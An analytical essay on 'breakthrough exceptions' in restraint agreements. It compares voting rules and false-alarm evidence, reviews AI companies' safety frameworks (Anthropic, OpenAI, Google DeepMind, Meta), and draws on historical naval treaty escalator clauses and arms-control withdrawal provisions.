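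The same thing happens to the five parties under a unanimity rule when M is nine times F. Suppose E sees no breakthrough. Its vote matters only if A, B, C and D all vote yes. If those four vote on their own evidence, the chance of a real breakthrough is 98%, even after counting E's evidence against it, so E should vote yes. But the others can reason the same way, which makes their yes votes less informative. Parties that see no breakthrough have no reason to prefer either vote when each of them votes yes about 45% of the time.

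| Rule, with M = 9F | False alarm | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| All five, each voting on its own evidence | 0.001% | 33% |
| All five, each voting strategically | 3.4% | 56% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 94% |

Strategic voting raises unanimity's false-alarm rate more than 3,000-fold, making unanimity worse than three of five on both errors. With twelve parties instead of five, the rate would be higher still, at 4.6%. Three of five gives parties no such reason to vote against their own evidence. If E sees nothing and has the deciding vote, exactly two other parties have seen a breakthrough. Two sightings out of five put the chance of a real breakthrough at under 4%, below the 10% bar, so E should vote no, as its own evidence suggests.

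Under the any-one rule, a party is tempted to keep quiet, because its alarm matters only if nobody else raises one, and a lone sighting is usually wrong. In the equilibrium with M at nine times F, a party that sees a breakthrough reports it only 39% of the time. This cuts false alarms from 41% to 18%, but it also cuts detection from nearly 100% to 84%. A party that would gain from dropping the cap would have much less reason to keep quiet.

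Laboratory evidence supports part of this theory. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave each volunteer private evidence about a question with a right answer, then had groups vote on it. Under unanimity, many did vote for the equivalent of conviction when their own evidence pointed to innocence. But the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction. Their experimental results, both the individual votes and the group verdicts, could be explained by a model in which people respond to incentives but sometimes make mistakes. Under unanimity, one mistaken vote to acquit prevents a conviction, whereas a majority can still convict despite it.

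Coughlan (2000) replied in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* by adding two features of real juries to the model: a possible mistrial when jurors disagree, and communication before the vote. With either feature, it can be in jurors' interest to vote honestly under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

Both features have counterparts in a breakthrough exception. The parties could treat a divided vote as an order for further inspection, so a lone no vote would not decide the matter in B's favour, though the delay may be exactly what B needs. They could also compare their evidence before voting. If all five weighed false alarms against missed emergencies in the same way and reported honestly, they could agree to all vote yes whenever at least three of them had seen a breakthrough. Unanimity would then have the same error rates as the three-of-five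 rule. But jurors mostly want the right verdict, while A may want the cap gone and B certainly wants to escape a finding against it, so the parties' reports to each other would be much less trustworthy than the model requires.

Discussion can also spoil good evidence. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) explains that organisations cannot simply pool their members' knowledge, partly because imperfect communication distorts information and can contaminate what each person knew. If A speaks first and persuasively, C may start to see a breakthrough in records that had left it unconvinced. It would be sensible for each party to lodge a written assessment with the inspectorate before they discuss the evidence and then vote. The assessments would also show who had changed their minds and how independent the final votes were.

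Jury theory and experiments disagree about whether requiring unanimity raises or lowers the number of false alarms. The main objection to unanimity is that it misses too many real breakthroughs, and that dispute doesn't affect it. In the five-party example, unanimity misses at least 44% of real breakthroughs whether the parties vote honestly or strategically, unless they can share their evidence candidly. Requiring only three of the five votes misses 6% and depends much less on trust.

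### Whether repeated false alarms wear out trust

Eight false alarms in five years might do harm that the tables leave out, by making the parties more sceptical of later alarms. If each party recognised a real breakthrough only 60% of the time instead of 80%, detection under the three-of-five rule would fall from 94% to 68%. F would then have to include some of the harm from the next missed emergency.

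The best experimental evidence comes from weather forecasting. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to decide repeatedly whether to salt a town's roads. Each participant saw a forecast of the overnight low and advice from a decision aid, and the researchers controlled how often that advice was a false alarm. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the experiment had 354 participants and found a statistically significant but moderate "cry wolf" effect. The researchers knew of no earlier controlled experiment that had demonstrated this effect for weather decisions.

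Research on machine alarms mostly suggests that false alarms make people less responsive. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that safety engineers usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible, and that most of the resulting alarms are false. Operators may then trust the system less, respond more slowly or ignore it. The any-one rule applies the same fail-safe design to an international agreement. Studies of drivers are less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites earlier simulator experiments in which false alarms reduced compliance, and others in which compliance hardly varied with the false-alarm rate. In one experiment it cites, imperfect alarms helped because drivers who had learned to ignore them were less affected when the system missed a hazard.

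Some specialists doubt that "warning fatigue" matters much in real disasters. *‘Deaf Ears’*, a conference paper on bushfire warnings in Australia, says that disaster theorists regard it as a myth, and that officials who believe in it may play down a threat or delay a warning. Evidence from volcanic eruptions partly supports these specialists. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* accepts that false alarms can weaken the public's response, but notes that missed eruptions can do severe and lasting damage to trust. Observers later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean justified, although no eruption followed. Failures to warn people before eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand drew lasting criticism.

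None of these settings is much like a restraint agreement. Participants in the road experiment learned from many quick trials, whereas five governments or companies might see only a handful of declarations, each followed by months of argument about whether it had been right. They would also know who had raised each alarm. If A had been wrong twice, C, D and E could reasonably discount A without ignoring D, which neither a driver nor a town with one forecaster can do. Some of the apparent loss of trust would also be accurate learning. If only 11% of declarations are right, a party whose threshold for acting is 20% ought to ignore them from the start.

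That is a reason for the panel to tell the parties more than yes or no. InsuranceNewsNet also reported that people were more likely to trust and follow weather warnings that included a probability. Under the sample clause, the panel would answer "no" whether the chance of a breakthrough was 30% or 1%. If the panel published its estimate, a party with a threshold of 20% could act on a 30% chance and disregard a 1% chance. If it turned out that B had not achieved a breakthrough, a 30% estimate would also harm the panel's reputation less than a flat declaration that B had.

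## Letting each AI company judge for itself

AI companies have no such panel to tell them how likely a rival's breakthrough is. Each company decides for itself when the exceptions in its safety policy apply. The most detailed example is an appendix on competitors in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks that took effect on 8 July.

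### When Anthropic promises to delay

The appendix describes three scenarios. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which are those Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. A model would qualify if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress described earlier would also meet the threshold.

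| Scenario | What Anthropic needs to know about competitors | What it then commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
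| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it reduces risk significantly more, and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a competitor that has weak safeguards and is about to build a highly capable model. A restrained party would most want a breakthrough exception in that situation, but Anthropic doesn't need one because it has not promised to delay there. It may still choose to delay, and it says it would strongly consider pausing to improve safety even in cases the appendix does not cover.

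Uncertainty about competitors can also leave Anthropic free to continue. Its promises to delay begin only once it has good evidence that its competitors are either behind or careful, whereas the cap in the five-party agreement stays in place until someone shows that B is close. Suppose Anthropic sees a 60% chance that no competitor is close, and a 70% chance that any competitors that are close all have strong safeguards. The chance that competitors are either behind or careful is then 60% + (40% × 70%), or 88%. If "clear" and "strong" evidence both mean 90% certainty, Anthropic has established neither scenario and has not promised to delay. Anthropic expects that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment.

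Ending a delay is easier than triggering one. Anthropic needs clear evidence of its lead to begin, but it can stop as soon as it no longer *believes* the lead is "significant", a term the policy does not define. The lead also shrinks during the delay. If Anthropic starts three months ahead, its rivals keep working at the same pace, and it considers anything over one month significant, the promise lasts two months whether or not the safety work is finished. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With leads that short, the first scenario would seldom apply for long.

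### Who decides inside Anthropic

The appendix does not name anyone to decide whether a scenario applies. Under the rest of the policy, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes many of the judgment calls on how to interpret and apply it. The officer and the chief executive approve the Risk Reports that the company publishes every three to six months, and make the final decision on any training or deployment that depends on those reports. They then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors.

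The board and the trust have more power when Anthropic uses its rivals' actions to justify a decision. The company may conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but that it adds relatively little to that risk by continuing. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The report must compare Anthropic's capabilities and safeguards with those of its competitors, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This is a real check, because the trustees can refuse and do not profit from approving. However, it may not apply if Anthropic ends a delay simply because it has lost its lead, which it could do without arguing that it adds little risk.

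External reviewers can criticise a decision but not block it. Anthropic must commission a review when a Risk Report covers highly capable models and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The trust can also request a review at any time. Anthropic selects the reviewers with the trust's approval, and they may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. They see a nearly unredacted report and may publish their disagreements without revealing confidential information. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days, so their criticism could arrive 37 days after the board received the report, when the decision may already have taken effect. They also see far more of Anthropic's work than of its rivals'.

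A dispute over the threshold in autumn 2026 showed how much room for judgment there is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to a private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report and other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that the public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that those models had not crossed the threshold.

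On 10 November Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the previous day, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But it is unclear whether the promises in the appendix now apply, because "highly capable" describes a model, and Anthropic's finding was about its rate of progress. The models it expects might count as ones it "will imminently develop", but the Responsible Scaling Officer would have to interpret that phrase. Anthropic told investors it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

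Outsiders cannot fully check the finding either. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's review, although METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing material. Zinner reports that the information METR could not publish included forecasts for future models. Anthropic based its November finding on forecasts of that kind.

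Anthropic can also change the test, as it did on 8 July, a week before the date for which METR assessed its models. A doubled pace means two years of normal progress in one. Under the revised threshold, the pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without that help. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, and AI tools brought it back to the old rate. AI would have doubled the pace, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which had been hard to define. That aim is reasonable, and the company has to publish every change, but no outsider has to agree to it. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

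### The pause promised in 2023

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, was much firmer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Even that promise had a narrow exception in the 2023 text, which allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would do this only in consultation with governments, and would justify the decision publicly. In October 2024 it adopted a wider exception. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It would then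 have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate, but it no longer had to consult governments first.

The rewrite of 24 February 2026 went further and separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry. In its announcement of version 3.0 (2026), Anthropic gave several reasons. It said its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. On biological weapons, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those results did not show that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time longer studies finished. Governments had also been slow to act, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND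 described its own highest standard for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) as "currently not possible". In the policy itself, Anthropic adds the familiar argument that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

The argument about ambiguity also casts doubt on the new promises to delay, because they depend on evidence about rivals. If Anthropic could not tell whether its own models had crossed a threshold, it will find it even harder to tell whether a rival's have. Ambiguity could equally have been a reason to keep the promise to pause and let someone else judge when it applied. The argument about rivals setting the pace is stronger, but it does not apply to a company with a comfortable lead, which may be why the appendix still contains a promise to delay in that case.

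Critics of Anthropic's approach object to making safety conditional on rivals. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström argued that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay or prevent it. He supports a position called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"), under which a rival's breakthrough is never a good reason to resume.

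Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that a company at the frontier can improve how the others behave through a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract recruits and customers and competitors then copy them. He conceded that this works better for a leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic is therefore encouraging others to race to superintelligence too, and that its safety practices are still far from adequate. The dispute depends partly on whether a company that stopped alone would slow its rivals or only lose its influence over them.

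### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version published in April 2025, has a clause that is closer to a conventional exception. The framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, of which "High" and "Critical" require safeguards. Another developer might build or release a system at one of those levels without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements for that type of capability, on four conditions:

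1. It can rigorously confirm that this has happened.
2. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI itself checks the first two conditions. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Outsiders can easily see whether OpenAI has announced a change, but the information it shares determines whether they can test the fourth condition.

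OpenAI's clause reverses the burden of proof in Anthropic's. If OpenAI is only 60% sure that a rival has released a dangerous system, it has not rigorously confirmed this and must keep its safeguards. The clause also covers a different kind of emergency. OpenAI can use it against a careless rival, even one that is technically behind. It allows only weaker safeguards, because there is no limit on the pace of development for it to suspend. A could not use this clause if B were close to automating AI research but had excellent safeguards.

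The fourth condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it would if companies could measure one another's safeguards accurately. Suppose A and B both adopt the clause and start with safeguards worth 80 points on some scale. Each underestimates the other by 10 points and, when it relaxes, aims for one point above what it thinks the other has. A believes B is at 70 and drops to 71. B believes A is at 61 and drops to 62. A then believes B is at 52 and drops to 53. Throughout, each company sincerely thinks it is the more careful one. The second condition ought to stop this, but a company can easily persuade itself that each small step adds almost no risk.

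### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind gave itself more freedom than OpenAI did in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025. It wrote that some safeguards do little for society unless all the relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It set no standard of evidence for this exception and included none of OpenAI's conditions. The wording is so vague that an outsider would struggle to show that the company had misused the exception.

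Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, has no explicit exception for rivals, but one of its definitions could have the same effect. Meta would stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" one of a set of catastrophic scenarios and the company could not mitigate the risk. If a rival had already released a model that enabled the same scenario, Meta's model might no longer be unique. Meta's obligation to stop would then weaken without any declaration that others could dispute. Drafters who want rivals' conduct to matter only through a formal exception should check their definitions for words such as "uniquely" and "additional".

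### Anthropic's restraints of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced two restraints that went beyond the July policy. Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on more capable successors. It also delayed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better systems for detecting misuse, and was moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work.

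Neither restraint came with a published exception for a rival's progress. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic may lengthen the 14-day wait over time, and will extend the training delay if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory in January. Neither extension depends on what competitors do. But Amodei called the wait an experiment, and the company did not name an outside body that would have to agree before the wait could end. In practice, Anthropic could lift either restraint itself, because of a rival's progress or for any other reason. The July policy predates both restraints, so its rules for approving changes do not clearly protect them.

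The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in the performance of its Gemini models, as Constantin reported. Anthropic went ahead with its restraints anyway, but under a condition as loose as "a rival is close to automating AI research", DeepMind's statement might have been enough for a declaration.

People disagree about how much it gave up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that the training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this was slightly too low. The effect is small because other research continues during the delay. The 14-day wait has a larger effect in Lifland's model. If it applied throughout the coming acceleration, it would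 delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

Häggström calculated a larger total delay from the 14-day waits, 84 days, but still considered it pitifully short for a company that could choose to stop. He assumed that six more generations of models would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, and that no progress would happen during each wait. Amodei himself recommended that lawmakers begin with a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times took the gap between that and 14 days as a sign of the pressure from investors to keep releasing models.

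Short restraints like these hardly need a breakthrough exception. If a rival suddenly pulled ahead and Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait, it would lose at most two weeks' use of its newest model in research, and it could still use its older models. The case for an exception is much stronger if the wait lasts several months, because a company could then lose its whole lead before it was allowed to respond.

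### What a company can and cannot see

The clearest advantage of letting a company judge for itself is speed, because its executives can meet the same day. They do not have to show their secrets to competitors. They also know which of their own projects they could restart and how long that would take, which affects how much a suspension would help.

But a company knows mostly about its own work, and even that knowledge is imperfect. In an amended filing on 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration in its own development until after it had happened, Zinner reported. A company can buy access to a rival's released models and test them, but it cannot test models the rival uses only in its own laboratories, where a breakthrough in automated research would probably first appear.

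The conflict of interest makes this limited view of rivals more dangerous. Suppose, using invented rates, that a company detects a real breakthrough 60% of the time, wrongly sees one 20% of the time when there is none, and starts with a 5% chance that a rival has made one. Its declarations would be right 14% of the time. If a missed emergency were nine times as bad as a false alarm, declarations would be worth acting on when they were right more than 10% of the time, so these would just qualify. Now suppose that commercial pressure makes the company quicker to see breakthroughs, so that it detects 70% of real ones but raises false alarms 40% of the time. Its declarations would be right only 8% of the time, too rarely to justify acting on them. A moderate bias can therefore make a barely useful judge worse than having no exception.

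Anthropic's conduct in November is some evidence against assuming that a company will always judge in its own favor. It declared that it had met its own threshold and delayed a training run in the month of its stock-market debut, when it had strong reasons to appear to be moving fast. Its shares had fallen below their offer price the week before Amodei's announcement, according to The Straits Times. However, declaring the threshold met did not by itself oblige the company to stop anything, and by Lifland's estimate the training delay did it little harm. Nobody has yet seen how a company would judge a rival's progress when keeping its promise meant losing its lead.

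False alarms can also spread between companies. Suppose five companies will each resume faster development if they believe a rival is racing ahead. If each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly believing this, the chance that at least one does is 67%. The first company to resume then gives the others a real reason to follow, because a competitor is now accelerating. Their decisions may be honest and well supported even though the original breakthrough never happened.

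A company could reduce this danger without losing much speed. Anthropic already requires approval from its board and its trust when it relies heavily on the argument that it adds little to a risk that others already pose. It could require the same approval to end a delay on the grounds that it has lost its lead, and give the trustees a few days to answer. The trustees would still depend largely on the company's evidence about its rivals, but the people who gain from resuming would no longer make the final decision alone.

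## Letting each state judge for itself

Arms control treaties usually let each government decide for itself when its security requires release from the limits. The closest precedents for a breakthrough exception are two warship treaties that leading naval powers signed in London in 1930 and 1936. Both had an "escalator clause" that let a party exceed some of the limits, without leaving the treaty, in response to what an outside power was building.

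### The escalator clauses of 1930 and 1936

Naval treaties had given weight to a party's own opinion since 1922. Article XXI of that year's Washington treaty (text held by the National Library of New Zealand) entitled a power to a conference if changed circumstances materially affected its naval security "in the opinion of that Power". But it was entitled only to the conference, and the others could refuse any change.

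Article 21 of the 1930 treaty, which Papers Past reproduces from an official printing, gave a state's own opinion far more effect. It applied to the United States, Britain and Japan, the three powers that had accepted limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. If one of them thought an outsider's new construction materially affected its security, it had to tell the other two how much extra tonnage it wanted and why. It could then go ahead at once, even if they disagreed. The other two could each add a proportionate amount in the same category of ship. A party therefore had less reason to exaggerate an outside threat, because it would gain little advantage over the other two.

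All three used the clause in 1936, largely to keep old ships they would otherwise have had to give up. Britain first tried to negotiate an allowance for extra destroyers. In a telegram filed by the State Department as *500.A15A3/1777*, US Secretary of State Cordell Hull told his ambassador in London that it would be better for Britain to invoke Article 21, and that the United States would then reserve the right to a proportionate excess. In July Britain announced that it would keep 40,000 tons of over-age destroyers above its limit of 150,000. The Horowhenua Chronicle's *OLD NAVAL VESSELS* (1936) reported that the United States "very reluctantly" did the same. Japan's share came to about 28,000 tons, but it had too few old destroyers to fill it, so it proposed to keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines.

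Submarines were a different category, so Washington suggested that Japan invoke Article 21 separately for them. Turner and Dooman recorded in *500.A15A3/1857* that Japan gave as its reason "the requirements of national defense in the present international situation". It named no outside power and no new construction, although the clause depended on both. The American officials said they appreciated the move and handed the Japanese diplomat a statement that his government had the right to be "the sole judge" of whether its security required the extra submarines. The duty to give reasons had no effect here because nobody wanted to question them. Not much was at stake either. The US ambassador, Robert Bingham, reported in *500.A15A3/1817* that Britain did not find the practical consequences of some old submarines very alarming.

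The 1936 London Naval Treaty, whose main parties were the United States, Britain and France, capped battleships at 35,000 tons and their guns at 14 inches. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any power that had signed the earlier Washington treaty had not accepted the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937. Japan, which had not signed the 1936 treaty, refused, and the limit rose without a declaration. The rule could be automatic because nobody could dispute whether a government had accepted the limit by the deadline.

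A foreign shipyard is harder to read, so the tonnage limit had a more elaborate exception. Under Article 25, in the text on NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, it worked in four steps:

1. An outside power authorises, builds or acquires a ship that breaks the treaty's limits.
2. A party considers that its national security requires it to depart from the limits, and tells the others precisely how far it will go and why.
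3. The parties consult, with the aim of keeping the departures as small as possible.
4. Three months after the first notice, every party may depart from the limits, unless they have agreed otherwise.

Article 25 made the first step a question of fact rather than opinion. But the treaty gave no court or commission the job of answering it, so in practice the party that wanted bigger ships would decide that too. A departure could also last until the treaty expired at the end of 1942. The treaty's wartime exception required the parties to meet after the fighting and set a date for restoring the limits. Article 25 had no such requirement, which made it closer to an amendment than a suspension.

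### Japan's silence in 1938

In January 1938 the US naval attaché in Tokyo reported that Japan was building two battleships of well over 35,000 tons. According to NavWeaps, the British, German and French attachés estimated 45,000 tons and the Italian 46,000, while the Soviet attaché thought the ships would barely exceed the 35,000-ton limit.

On 5 February Britain, France and the United States asked Japan for assurances. In notes quoted by ibiblio, they warned that without a denial they would have to treat the reports as authentic. Japan refused a week later, as the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament (Hansard, *HC Deb 14 February 1938 vol 331 c1515*, 1938). Papers Past's *DETAILS REFUSED* reported Japan's complaint that it was unfair to imply it was violating treaties it had not signed. Japanese naval circles also argued that a country with a weaker navy needed secrecy, according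 to Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH*. That argument is plausible, so Japan might have refused even if its ships had been within the limits.

The three governments then had to decide whether Japan's silence was enough to invoke the clause. *500.A15A5 Construction/124*, a telegram from Johnson at the US embassy in London, described a meeting at which France said it had been unable to confirm that Japan was building such ships. Japan's ambassador had meanwhile asked the Foreign Office, on his own initiative, what assurances would avert escalation. British officials answered that Japan would have to state that it was not building outside the limits and did not intend to, give maximum figures for tonnage and guns, and warn the others before any change. They did not expect much to come of this, and suggested invoking the clause without delay and continuing to talk during the three months before it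 took effect.

The Americans knew what they wanted despite their doubts about the evidence. On 8 March Hull (1938), in *500.A15A5 Construction/127*, admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that Japan had authorised or built an oversized ship, and he therefore considered Article 25 open to serious objection. He preferred Article 26, which covered any other change of circumstances that affected a party's security "in his opinion", although on its face it released a party only from its announced building programme and not from the size limits. A few days later Hull, in *500.A15A5 Construction/133*, gave way on the choice of article. He proposed to cite Japan's refusal to answer as the reason for accepting the reports, and warned that the United States might act alone if the talks dragged on.

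Britain and the United States published their notices on 1 April. France declined to invoke the clause unless another European power exceeded the limit. On 30 June the three signed a protocol that raised the limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. The First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that this was more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure they could agree on, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 30 June 1938 vol 337 cc2130-2* (1938). Britain said it would build nothing over 40,000 tons for the time being.

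Japan had laid down the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, three months before anyone asked about it, and began a sister ship, *Musashi*, on 29 March 1938. Their design called for 18.1-inch guns and 64,000 tons, which was 83% over the old tonnage limit and 42% over the new one. The declaration was therefore correct, but the governments that made it had badly underestimated the ships and did not learn the truth for years. According to NavWeaps, US naval intelligence put the ships at 35,000 tons in October 1942 and still listed *Yamato* at 40,000 in August 1944, months after experts had studied a photograph and concluded that it must displace at least 60,000.

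This is good evidence that a breakthrough exception should allow a party to act on suspicion. Japan's silence would have made a standard of near certainty impossible to meet, as would B's closed records, and France might have blocked the invocation if every party had needed to consent. But Hull already wanted bigger ships, so the evidence did not force Washington to its conclusion. The same clause and reasoning would still have released the United States if the Soviet attaché had been the best informed.

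The episode also shows how self-judgement affects bargaining. Britain reportedly did not want to exceed 42,500 tons, while Hull insisted that he wanted no upper limit. If the talks failed, everyone would be free to build ships of any size after three months. That suited the United States better than Britain or France, and the result was closer to what the United States wanted. Consultation still had some effect, because the Americans accepted a tonnage limit. The clause also did not bring down the whole treaty system, although Britain had planned to warn Tokyo that it would, according to the State Department's *500.A15A5/851a*. Italy joined the new protocol in December 1938, as UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938) records.

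The three-month wait did the United States little harm. It did not lay down its first 45,000-ton battleship, *Iowa*, until June 1940, two years after it was free to do so. The same wait could do more harm in an AI agreement, because a rival can improve its software far faster than navies built battleships.

### Leaving when "supreme interests" are at stake

Later arms control treaties mostly dropped the escalator clause and kept only a right to withdraw. Since the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the usual formula has allowed a party to withdraw "if it decides that extraordinary events", related to the treaty's subject, have jeopardised its supreme interests. The words "if it decides" leave the judgement to that party, which must describe the events but need not convince anyone else.

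| Treaty | What has to happen | Who must receive the reasons | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1930 (Article 21) | An outsider's building affects the party's security, in its own opinion | The other parties | None |
| London, 1936 (Article 25) | An outsider breaks the limits, and the party considers a departure necessary | The other parties | Three months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (Article X) | The party decides that its supreme interests are in jeopardy | All parties and the UN Security Council | Three months |
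| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (Article XV) | The same | The other party | Six months |
| New START (Article XIV) | The same | The other party | Three months |
| Landmine convention (Article 20) | Nothing in particular | All parties, the UN secretary-general and the Security Council | Six months, or longer if the state is at war |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) prohibits most states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) interprets Article X as allowing those states to leave and acquire them if they feel threatened, which comes close to a breakthrough exception. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993 but suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, claiming that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It cited American threats and a hostile resolution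 by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check compliance with the treaty.

Other states disputed this arithmetic, which gave the other parties one day to respond instead of three months. The Security Council discussed the withdrawal in April 2003 but took no action, and the NPT's members have never formally settled whether North Korea is still a party. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The IAEA had already found it in breach of its inspection agreement when it announced its withdrawal. A self-judging exit is particularly useful to a government with violations to hide, because it can leave before the others finish investigating.

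The United States followed the procedure of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet (later Russian) defences against long-range missiles, much more carefully. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records that President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 and that the United States left exactly six months later, on 13 June 2002. The notice cited the danger that other states and terrorist groups would acquire weapons of mass destruction and, in some cases, long-range missiles to carry them, but it did not accuse Russia of anything.

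Bush objected to the ABM Treaty's limits before he cited "extraordinary events" as grounds for leaving it. *The United States' Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* (2002) quotes a May 2001 speech in which he argued that no treaty was in America's interests if it prevented the country from pursuing promising defensive technology. The natural remedy for that complaint would have been an amendment, but this would have required Russia's agreement, and withdrawal did not. Russia called the withdrawal "a mistake" but said that it did not feel threatened, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017). The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a separate agreement to cut long-range nuclear weapons.

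Neither party used the withdrawal clause of New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia announced in February 2023 that it was "suspending" its participation but would still respect the numerical limits. The treaty had no provision for suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid. Inspections did not resume before the treaty expired in February 2026. When a treaty offers only a permanent exit, a state that wants something less than withdrawal may invent its own option, with no agreement on which duties continue. The drafters of an AI agreement would probably want a suspension to lift the limits but keep inspections running, the reverse of what Russia chose.

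### The landmine withdrawals of 2025

A state can leave the 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines by explaining its reasons and waiting six months, without even claiming that its supreme interests are in danger. Five countries near Russia gave notice in 2025: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months later. All five countries cited the threat from Russia, which never joined the convention and had used mines extensively in Ukraine.

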